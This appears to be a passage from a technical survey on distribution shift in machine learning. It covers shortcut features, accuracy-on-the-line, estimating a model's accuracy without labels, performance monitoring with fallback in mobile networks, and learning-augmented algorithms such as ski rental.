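1. Inputs of class +1 are Gaussian around a point m, those of class −1 are Gaussian around −m, and both have standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has accuracy Φ(θ·m/σ).
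2. The shift multiplies m by α and σ by γ, and adds to m a step of length β in a random direction u. The accuracy becomes Φ((αθ·m + βθ·u)/(γσ)).
3. With d inputs, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so θ·u is only about 1/√d. For large d, accuracy on the probit scale is simply multiplied by α/γ.

If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 98% falls to 92%, and 80% falls to 72%. The third step requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier, so the argument fails if the shift targets the features the classifier relies on.

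The line also serves as a baseline for robustness. A training method that improves accuracy in both environments may only have moved the network along the line, so researchers credit it with "effective robustness" only if the network does better in the new environment than the line predicts from its accuracy in the original one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a similar line for the agreement between pairs of networks, which can be used to predict accuracy without labels.

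Even some simple shifts give only a loose linear relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the shifted ones. When Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together, so independent noise is strong in directions where the images hardly vary, and classifiers that use those directions lose the most accuracy.

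### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts, which may label any animal on grass a cow.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment. The task has two classes and two features, shape and colour. A classifier that uses only shape is right about 85% of the time in any environment. Colour matches the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in use. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the accuracy of classifiers trained in the ordinary way rose towards 99% in training and fell to 14% in use.

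A simplified version shows why. Suppose shape and colour are yes-or-no clues that err independently. Shape is right 85% of the time, and colour is right with probability p in training and 1 − p in use. When the clues disagree, the best rule for the training data is to follow the more reliable one. Once p exceeds 85%, the classifier therefore always follows colour, and its accuracy is p in training and 1 − p in use, or 98% and 2% at p = 0.98. The classifier in the experiment got 14% rather than 2%, so it presumably still made some use of shape.

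The new environment is no harder than the old one. Colour is as informative when it is wrong 98% of the time as when it is right 98% of the time, so a designer who knew about the reversal could do as well as before. The whole fall from 99% to 14% is therefore mismatch penalty. The classifier that uses only shape also has a penalty, of about 14 points, because it ignores the information in colour, but ignoring colour keeps its accuracy the same in both environments.

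*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a detector on photographs in which colour was linked to whether a vehicle was a bus or a truck. When the strength of the link rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detector's precision score for trucks fell by 21% on test images without the link.

In these examples, the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why networks use shortcuts even in easy tasks where doing so doesn't improve accuracy. They find two causes in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

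A short calculation illustrates the statistical cause. Suppose shape now gives the right label on every example, and colour agrees with the label on 98% of them. Both features are −1 or +1, and gradient descent on log loss fits one weight to each, starting from zero. At first the weight on colour grows 96% as fast as the weight on shape, because colour's average agreement with the label is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, compared with 1 for shape. It levels off near ½ ln(0.98/0.02), or 1.95, where the 98% of examples that raise it balance the 2% that lower it. The weight on shape keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of 1, it takes about a billion steps to reach ten times the weight on colour. Until then, colour can decide the answer for any new object whose shape is hard to make out.

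### Why benchmarks rarely show shortcuts

In the colour experiment, the classifiers that did best in training did worst in use, which is the opposite of accuracy on the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels can cause the same reversal when the inputs include many irrelevant features. A network that fits a wrong label has to use irrelevant details to tell that example from its neighbours. This may do little harm on more data of the same kind, but it can cause many errors when a shift changes those details.

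If shortcuts are common, it is puzzling that accuracy before a shift and accuracy after it usually rise together, and that special methods for handling shifts have shown so little benefit. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

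In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute both results to the choice of test data. They argue that many popular benchmarks contain no change that makes a shortcut harmful, so relying on shortcuts doesn't lower a network's accuracy on them. By this argument, a close fit to the line is a reason to doubt that a benchmark tests for shortcuts.

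Average accuracy can also hide failures on some of the new images. Suppose a better network gains 10 points on 80% of them but loses 10 points on the other 20%, where a shortcut misleads it. Its average accuracy still rises by 6 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for such images. They found coherent groups in which the usual positive relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data broke down. The coherence of these groups is important evidence that the failures are real, because a search through enough subsets will always find some that reverse the trend by chance.

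Results on benchmarks with deliberate shortcuts support the argument. In Waterbirds, land birds usually appear on land backgrounds and water birds on water. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that a form of training for the worst case raised accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and by 49.5% on a dataset of celebrity faces. Several older methods that align features did worse than ordinary training, which is consistent with the theory of alignment. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it also uses a few unlabelled images from the new environment.

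### Equal test scores, different networks

Several solutions often fit the training data equally well, and a network's random starting weights may decide which one it reaches. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of a standard ImageNet network that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but more than 2 percentage points on pixelated ones.

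A medical dataset in *WILDS* called Camelyon17 shows a much larger spread. The task is to detect tumour tissue in small patches from microscope slides. The test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of network from several random seeds. Networks that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Among these networks, the ordinary test score could not be used to tell which would work at the new hospital.

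Random seeds explain only part of the spread, which remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged results for each kind of network over ten training runs. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the original scores predict accuracy on new data any better.

Some of the spread may also come from the test set. Patches from one slide look alike, so a network tends to get many right or wrong together. If the test patches came from ten slides, misreading the stain on one slide could lower accuracy by ten points. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many similar copies of a few test images, accuracy after the shift became much more variable.

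### Which part of the environment changed

Photographs of new places mostly bring a covariate shift, but in tables of data about people, the relation between input and output often changes too. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that changes in this relation were the most common kind of shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) found that the loss of accuracy was closely related to changes in how common each label was. Collecting a wider range of inputs, which is often good advice for photographs, cannot by itself repair either change.

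A pure covariate shift can also greatly increase error if it is large enough. In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks, which combine each data point's features with those of its neighbours, on artificial data with a linear relation between inputs and output. They then shifted the inputs by about five standard deviations without changing the relation. Mean squared error rose by a factor of 48 to 316. Ordinary linear regression would have had almost no error in either condition, so nearly all of the loss is mismatch penalty. The test is deliberately extreme, so it provides little evidence about typical shifts.

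*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that predict where vehicles will go. The team split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in different ways and trained each program afresh for every split. One split was random, a control that most benchmarks lack, and the error in the predicted end position was within 1.3% of its value on the validation scenes. In another split, the test scenes were those with the most bystanders, meaning road users who did not affect the car in question, and the team deleted the bystanders from them. Ideally the deletion would make no difference, but the error of four modern networks rose by 21% to 27%.

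The error of a simple predictor that receives no information about the map or other road users also rose, by 12%. Deleting bystanders cannot have affected this predictor, so its error must have risen because of other differences between the scenes, such as movements that are harder to predict. The same differences may explain a substantial part of the networks' loss of accuracy. For three of the four networks, the shift would have looked like an improvement if measured only by the rate of predicted collisions, which fell by more than a third, presumably because there were fewer road users left to collide with.

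### Whether pretrained models are robust or have seen more

Most large networks are now pretrained on a broad collection of data, so it is hard to say what counts as new to them. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a specific task were more accurate in both the original and the new environment than networks without pretraining. On new CIFAR-10 images and on satellite images, the two accuracies were related by the same line as for networks without pretraining, but on animal photographs from new cameras they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

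They also applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without any training on it. Training on ImageNet should give these networks no advantage on the original test images over the new ones. Their accuracy still fell on the new images, but by less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the new images being harder.

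CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions from the web, did far better than earlier networks on drawings, sketches and other unusual versions of the ImageNet classes. But the web is full of drawings and sketches, so CLIP may have seen similar images in training. To test this, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the images most similar to the test images from a large web collection and trained CLIP again (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*). Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

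In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the same group applied a stricter filter. They trained CLIP only on natural photographs, with no drawings or other renditions, and much of its advantage on renditions disappeared. The two results are compatible because CLIP needs to have seen sketches, though not one like the sketch in the test. Its robustness comes largely from training data broad enough to include many of the shifts it is tested on.

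Broad training has not removed shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests models on questions about images in which a misleading association suggests the wrong answer. The best model answered 37.9% correctly. The questions started from errors that a leading model of the time had made, so the score does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of other misleading associations raised accuracy to about 78%, which means much of the loss was avoidable.

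The training data of most leading models are secret, so Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, define unusual data by their content, as common objects that are either marginal to the scene or in an uncommon form. They select objects that several image-and-caption models match poorly with their names, and people then check the selection. Ten vision-language models did notably worse on the resulting 40,000 yes-or-no questions than on ordinary ones. Some of this drop follows from the method, because objects that some models recognise poorly are likely to be hard for others.

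Measurements on language models are harder to interpret because better models tend to do better on every test. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the effect of performance on the training task before comparing scores on different shifted test sets. Without this step, two test sets could appear to measure the same kind of robustness when both actually measure general ability.

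Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions in a benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 language benchmarks with 36 models and removed questions from topics that had too many similar ones. Accuracy on a benchmark of general yes-or-no questions hardly changed, but accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often changed significantly. The remaining questions were unchanged, so a score can move noticeably without any new data.

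### A weather model that never saw the strongest storms

Researchers seldom know exactly what data a large model was trained on, but they can control it by retraining the model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast global weather from past records. They trained one version on all the records from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same records without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. They then tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

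The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. It had trained on many weaker storms but did not extrapolate from them. Since both versions have the same design and were tested on the same storms, the difference in their accuracy is close to a direct measurement of the mismatch penalty. An average score for global weather would have hidden this difference, because such storms occupy a tiny part of the globe for a few days a year.

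Other versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They could still forecast category 5 storms there with some skill, so what the network had learned about strong storms in one ocean carried over to another. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly identify the region. As with CLIP and sketches, the network could handle a familiar kind of event in a new setting, but not a kind that was missing from its training data.

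### A sepsis score in use

The sepsis score that Cai and colleagues cite is a rare case in which outsiders checked a widely used product against its maker's figures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score, sold by the medical-records company Epic, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) applied the score to 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

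The usual measure for such scores is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The company had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At a warning threshold within the company's recommended range, the score flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

The shortfall is thus between 0.13 and 0.20, but its causes are uncertain. The Michigan patients may differ from those in the company's data, staff there may record or treat sepsis differently, and the two evaluations may have defined its onset differently. A different definition would change the result even with the same score and patients.

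## Estimating the loss in use and capping it

Measuring how far accuracy falls requires labelled data from the new environment, which a component in use rarely gets. For example, a phone never has access to the true channel, and a hospital may not find out for days whether a warning was right.

A component can therefore get much worse without anyone noticing, which *Cognitive Digital Twins for Self-Aware Channel Estimation* calls silent degradation. For a channel estimator, degradation is measured against the average error on the training distribution, with squared error divided by the squared size of the channel. Adding a monitor to the receiver can make the same loss visible, so whether the degradation is silent depends on the receiver as well as the estimator.

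An engineer can try to estimate the loss from unlabelled inputs, or can build the system so that the loss stays below a limit whatever the network outputs.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. If it is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so we can estimate its accuracy without labels. Networks that meet this condition on their training distribution seldom meet it after the distribution shifts. A common correction is to take the accuracy on held-out training data and subtract the fall in average confidence after the shift. This removes overconfidence the network already had, but not overconfidence that the shift adds.

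Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which has three steps.

1. Measure the error on held-out labelled data from the training distribution Q. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence that 10% of those held-out examples fall below. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. Count the share of unlabelled inputs from the new environment P with confidence below 0.7. If it is 25%, the estimated error is 25%.

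The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones that the network gets wrong, as long as there are equally many of both.

Garg and colleagues prove that the method is exact in a simple case where a classifier uses a shortcut. Suppose the classifier adds a shape clue and a colour clue. Shape always points to the right class, with a strength spread evenly between 0.2 and 4.2. Colour, the shortcut, has strength 1 and sometimes points to the wrong class. When colour is right, the total is at least 1.2 and the classifier is right. When colour is wrong, the classifier errs if shape's strength is below 1, which happens 20% of the time. The size of the total is below 0.4 also 20% of the time, when shape's strength is between 0.6 and 1.4, so 0.4 is the right threshold.

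If colour is wrong on 10% of inputs in training and 90% in use, the error rises from 2% to 18%. The estimate rises to 18% too, because errors and low totals both occur only when colour is wrong. If shape also weakens, to a strength between 0.2 and 1.2, the error is 72% but the estimate is only 54%.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in Garg and colleagues' experiments. The third method estimates the error as the rate at which two networks trained from different random seeds disagree.

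| Shift | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Kinds of animal absent from training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

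Thresholded confidence was the most accurate in every row, but it was still off by 11 points when the test contained new kinds of animal within familiar classes.

Later results are mixed. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests estimators on the two rarest classes of a cardiac task under artificial shifts. Average confidence missed the true accuracy by 15 points, and thresholded confidence missed it by 3. But *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that thresholded confidence and disagreement greatly overestimated accuracy on two real graphs where linked points often belong to different classes. The paper uses the estimate to correct the network's confidence, so the correction went in the wrong direction on these graphs.

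### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Agreement-on-the-Line* assumes only that a shift changes two networks' rate of agreement and their accuracy in the same way. It doesn't assume that agreement equals accuracy, because both networks can give the same wrong answer, for example when they rely on the same shortcut.

1. Take several networks. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on held-out inputs from Q and on unlabelled inputs from P.
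2. Convert both rates to the probit scale and fit a straight line through the pairs.
3. Use the same line to convert each network's accuracy under Q into an estimate of its accuracy under P.

On one of the repeated CIFAR-10 test sets, the line for agreement has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. A line fitted to the labelled accuracies has slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, the agreement line gives 88.6% on the new images and the accuracy line gives 87.9%.

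A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement in P. On the probit scale, with a as the slope, it sets

average accuracy of the pair in P = agreement in P + a × (average accuracy in Q − agreement in Q).

With at least three networks, these equations determine every network's accuracy. The networks can all be copies saved from a single training run.

The refined estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 2.1 on the new ImageNet images, where thresholded confidence was off by 1.1. They were off by about 5 points on the tumour images of Camelyon17 and on animal photographs from new cameras. A user could have anticipated both of these larger errors without labels, because the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement for the tumour images and 42% for the animals, and accuracy has followed a line only where agreement did. This link has been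 observed but not proved, and the slopes of the two lines match only for neural networks.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Yu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering ten methods, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained networks. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the networks exactly by their true accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. A method can score 1 even if it overestimates every network's accuracy by 20 points.

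Four methods did best overall: thresholded confidence, agreement, neighbourhood invariance and a form of optimal transport. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a network's answer stays the same after small changes to the image. The optimal transport method compares the classes the network predicts in use with the mix of true classes in held-out data.

| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Optimal transport |
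|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, repeated collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Animals, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. By that standard, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and thresholded confidence on 19. A negative correlation is worse than none, since choosing the network with the best score would tend to yield a bad network.

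The failures in the last two rows come from shortcuts. In a similar dataset of faces, nearly all the blond people in the training images are women, so networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. In such cases, confidence stays high while accuracy falls.

For optimal transport, there is probably another cause. The worst group in Waterbirds contains only water birds, on land backgrounds. A better network classifies more of them correctly, which can move its predictions further from the mix of land and water birds in the held-out data, so the method ranks it lower.

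### Scores computed from training data alone

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, use no data from the new environment. They link each image from the training distribution to its nearest neighbours of the same class, based on a network's internal features, and compute two numbers from the resulting graphs. One, which they call torsion, summarises how tangled the connections are overall. The other, a form of curvature, measures how much the neighbourhoods of linked images overlap.

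Across saved copies of a network trained on CIFAR-10, torsion had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on new images, and curvature had one of 0.68. Two much simpler measures had stronger correlations, 0.93 for anisotropy (how unevenly the features spread over directions) and −0.91 for the average size of the features. All four measures change during training, as does accuracy, so these correlations may partly reflect how long each copy had trained.

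The tests of model selection are also weak evidence. Torsion picked the best copy for the new CIFAR-10 images, but this was the last copy, which most engineers would have used anyway. Curvature picked a copy with 71% accuracy instead of 90%. Hazratian and Zia say a second test, on corrupted images from another dataset, used the same copies and training images. If so, each score should have picked the same copy in both tests, but torsion picked the copy from epoch 199 in the first and the one from epoch 20 in the second.

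A score that uses only training data can at best rank networks. It can't estimate the loss in a particular environment, because it has the same value whether the environment changes slightly or completely.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs are enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift fully determine how the output now depends on the input. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier.

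The influenza example shows why the error in use is hard to estimate from unlabelled data. In training, 10% of patients have influenza and 26% have a fever. The best classifier that observes only fever always answers "no influenza" and has an error of 10%. In use, 44% of patients have a fever. If this is a label shift caused by an epidemic, 40% of patients have influenza and the error is 40%. If it is a covariate shift, so that a feverish patient is as likely to have influenza as before, 15% of patients have it and the error is 15%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so a method that estimates the error correctly in one case must get it wrong in the other.

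*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example of pure concept shift, in which labels become random for some share of inputs. Accuracy falls, but confidence and agreement stay the same. The disagreement-discrepancy bound has the same limitation because it relies on an assumption about the true labels.

A few hundred labels are enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy in use, whatever the kind of shift. If it is right on 90% of 400 randomly chosen labelled inputs, its true accuracy is within about 3 points of 90%, with 95% confidence. *Audited Conformal Prediction* uses such labels to train a second, simpler model that predicts where the old classifier is still right.

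### Detecting unusual inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a single input is unlike the training data. A detector may flag an input if a network's prediction for it has low confidence, if a model of the training data gives it low probability, or if a network trained to reproduce its training data reproduces the input badly. The confidence test is unreliable for inputs far from the training data, because a network's confidence on them can approach 100%.

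No detector can catch every new environment. Suppose Q is continuous and a detector flags 5% of inputs from it. If every input in use comes from a tiny part of the region the detector accepts, the total variation between P and Q is close to 1, but the detector flags none of them. The same argument applies to any fixed detector, so detection has to rely on some assumption about which changes are likely.

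Detecting unusual inputs also does not measure accuracy, because an unusual input may be easy to classify and the correct label for a familiar one may have changed.

### Monitoring and fallback in mobile networks

*AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) reviews the procedures that 3GPP has defined for monitoring models in mobile networks and responding when they fail. A management function receives performance measurements and can select, switch or deactivate models, or fall back to a conventional method without machine learning.

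In channel prediction, a phone normally reports the state of the channel every 40 to 160 milliseconds, and a report may be out of date before the next one. A neural network on the phone therefore predicts the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead. The phone can check this prediction because the base station schedules a pilot close to the predicted moment, which lets the phone measure the channel. The score is the squared cosine of the angle between the prediction and the measurement, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

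3GPP defines three ways to report the result. The phone can send a one-bit warning once the score has stayed below a threshold for N checks in a row. It can send the score, in about 8 bits. Or it can send both the prediction and the measurement, which uses the most radio capacity. After a warning, the management function can send an update of a few kilobytes, return to an earlier model or go back to ordinary reporting. Waiting for several failures in a row reduces false alarms. If a sound model fails 5% of checks independently, the chance that it fails three in a row is 1 in 8,000.

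Huang and colleagues also list unsolved problems. The extra pilots use up some of the capacity that prediction was meant to save. If the phone compresses its report with one network and the base station restores it with another, the phone can't score the restored version because it doesn't have it. A low score can also have causes other than a wrong model. When the SNR drops, every predictor gets worse and a new model won't help. The decision to replace the model therefore depends on the mismatch penalty, which the monitor doesn't separate from the rest of the shortfall.

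*Cognitive Digital Twins* proposes a monitor for channel estimation, where no right answer arrives. One network learns to reproduce received pilots and does so badly when they are unfamiliar. The monitor also tracks changes in the estimator's internal activity. Moderate drift triggers fine-tuning. Severe drift switches the receiver to simple division of received pilots by known ones, while the system trains a replacement. (The paper attributes its three actions, continue, update and retire, to 3GPP's report, but the definition that Huang and colleagues quote uses other terms.)

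In simulations, two published estimators trained on pedestrian channels had an error of about 20% on vehicle channels, however high the SNR. The monitored system's error was 2% at an SNR of 30 dB, compared with about 0.8% for a linear estimator that knew the new channel's statistics. On a harder urban channel, the monitored system's error was 3.9%, compared with about 3.2% for the linear estimator.

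These results are for three simulated channel types. The monitor would miss a change confined to positions without pilots, and pilots occupy only 24 of the 1,008 positions in each block. The paper rules this out by assuming that any change in the distribution of the channel changes the distribution of the pilots. The system also tests its replacement on artificial channels from a generator that it fitted to the new pilots. The generator is itself an assumed model, and a fault in it would affect both training and testing.

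### Algorithms with predictions

A fallback can also guarantee a limit on the loss, even if nobody can say how wrong the network will be. Research on algorithms with predictions is about how to use a forecast while limiting the loss from a bad one. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) gives the usual motive, which is that algorithms built for the worst case are often too cautious on ordinary data, while learned ones have no guarantee after a distribution shift.

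The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and doesn't know how long the trip will last. A skier who knew would buy at the start of a trip of b days or more and rent for a shorter one, so the lowest possible cost is the smaller of b and the number of days. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice that minimum.

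*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, first published in 2018) adds a trained model's forecast of the number of days. Under the naive rule, the skier buys on the first day if the forecast is at least b and otherwise never buys. This is optimal when the forecast is right, but the cost has no limit if a trip forecast to be short keeps going. The paper's rule has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where smaller values mean more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least b, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, rounded up in both cases.

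1. If the forecast is long and right, the skier pays at most λb in rent plus b for the skis, or 1 + λ times the optimum. If it is short and right, renting throughout is optimal.
2. If the forecast is wrong, the worst moment for the trip to end is just after the purchase. With a long forecast, the skier has then paid about b + λb when λb would have been enough. With a short one, the cost is about b + b/λ instead of b. Both ratios are 1 + 1/λ.
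3. In between, the cost is at most 1 + λ times the optimum plus 1/(1 − λ) times the error of the forecast in days. For example, a trip with a short forecast that reaches day b/λ has an error of more than b/λ − b days, and the excess cost of b/λ is less than 1/(1 − λ) times that error.

With λ = 0.5, the cost is at most 1.5 times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most 3 times the optimum however wrong it is. As the error grows, the limit on this ratio rises as 1.5 + 2 × (error/optimum) until it reaches 3, when the error is three quarters of the optimum. The table shows some cases for b = 10.

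| Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Optimum | Naive rule | λ = 0.5 | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 300 | 10 | 300 | 29 | 19 |

The designer must decide how much protection to give up. With λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11. With λ = 1, the rule does not use the forecast and both limits are 2. Choosing the day of purchase at random improves the trade-off. For λ = 0.5 and a large b, it lowers the limits on the average cost to about 1.27 and 2.54. For small b, the second limit is higher by a factor of 1 + 1/b. The 2018 version left out this factor, so *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) also omits it.

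Kumar and colleagues apply the idea to a computer that must schedule jobs of unknown length. If it divides its time equally among the jobs, the sum of their completion times is at most twice the optimum. If it has forecasts of the job lengths, it can spend a share λ of its time on the jobs in their predicted order and divide the rest equally, so here a larger λ means more trust in the forecasts. The sum is then at most 1/λ times the optimum if the forecasts are right and 2/(1 − λ) times the optimum if they are wrong. At λ = 0.8, these limits are 1.25 and 10 times the optimum.

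These guarantees hold for every trip and every set of jobs, so they hold on average in any environment and don't depend on any distance between P and Q. Their benchmark is the best result possible with knowledge of the future, which is at least as good as the matched optimum. The ski rule with λ = 0.5 therefore costs at most three times the matched optimum on average, however wrong the forecasting model is.

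### What a cap requires

The same approach can limit the error of an estimator. In the Gaussian example, the raw observation has a mean squared error of 1 whatever the signal, because the noise has variance 1. Suppose the receiver uses a trained estimator but keeps its output within 1 of the observation. The root-mean-square error is then at most 1 + 1 = 2, so the mean squared error is at most 4. This bound holds for any estimator, including a network of any size.

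The table applies this limit to the designer's estimator, which halves the observation because it assumes a signal variance of 1.

| True signal variance | Matched optimum | Designer's estimator | With the limit | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 25.25 | 1.74 | 1.00 |

The limit adds 0.03 to the loss when the prior is right and reduces it by more than 23 when the prior is badly wrong. But the guaranteed maximum loss depends on the noise variance, and would be 16 instead of 4 if the variance were 9 instead of 1.

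This kind of cap therefore requires a fallback whose loss the designer knows in every environment that might occur, and a way to limit the damage before it is done. The skier can see each morning that the trip is still going on, and the receiver can compare the network's output with the raw observation. Renting cloud servers, storing frequently used data and scheduling jobs all meet both conditions.

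Many uses of large networks lack a running measure of loss or a safe fallback. A classifier that misses a tumour gets no signal that its errors are accumulating, and there is no safe label for its answers to stay close to. A doctor can serve as the fallback at a known cost per case, but unless the doctor checks every case, choosing which ones to pass on again depends on confidence or detection. Limiting the loss to a multiple of the optimum is also of little use where a perfect classifier would make no mistakes, because any multiple of zero is zero. Stopping a vehicle at speed may be dangerous, so its designer must first show that the backup controller is safe in every state from which it might have to take over.
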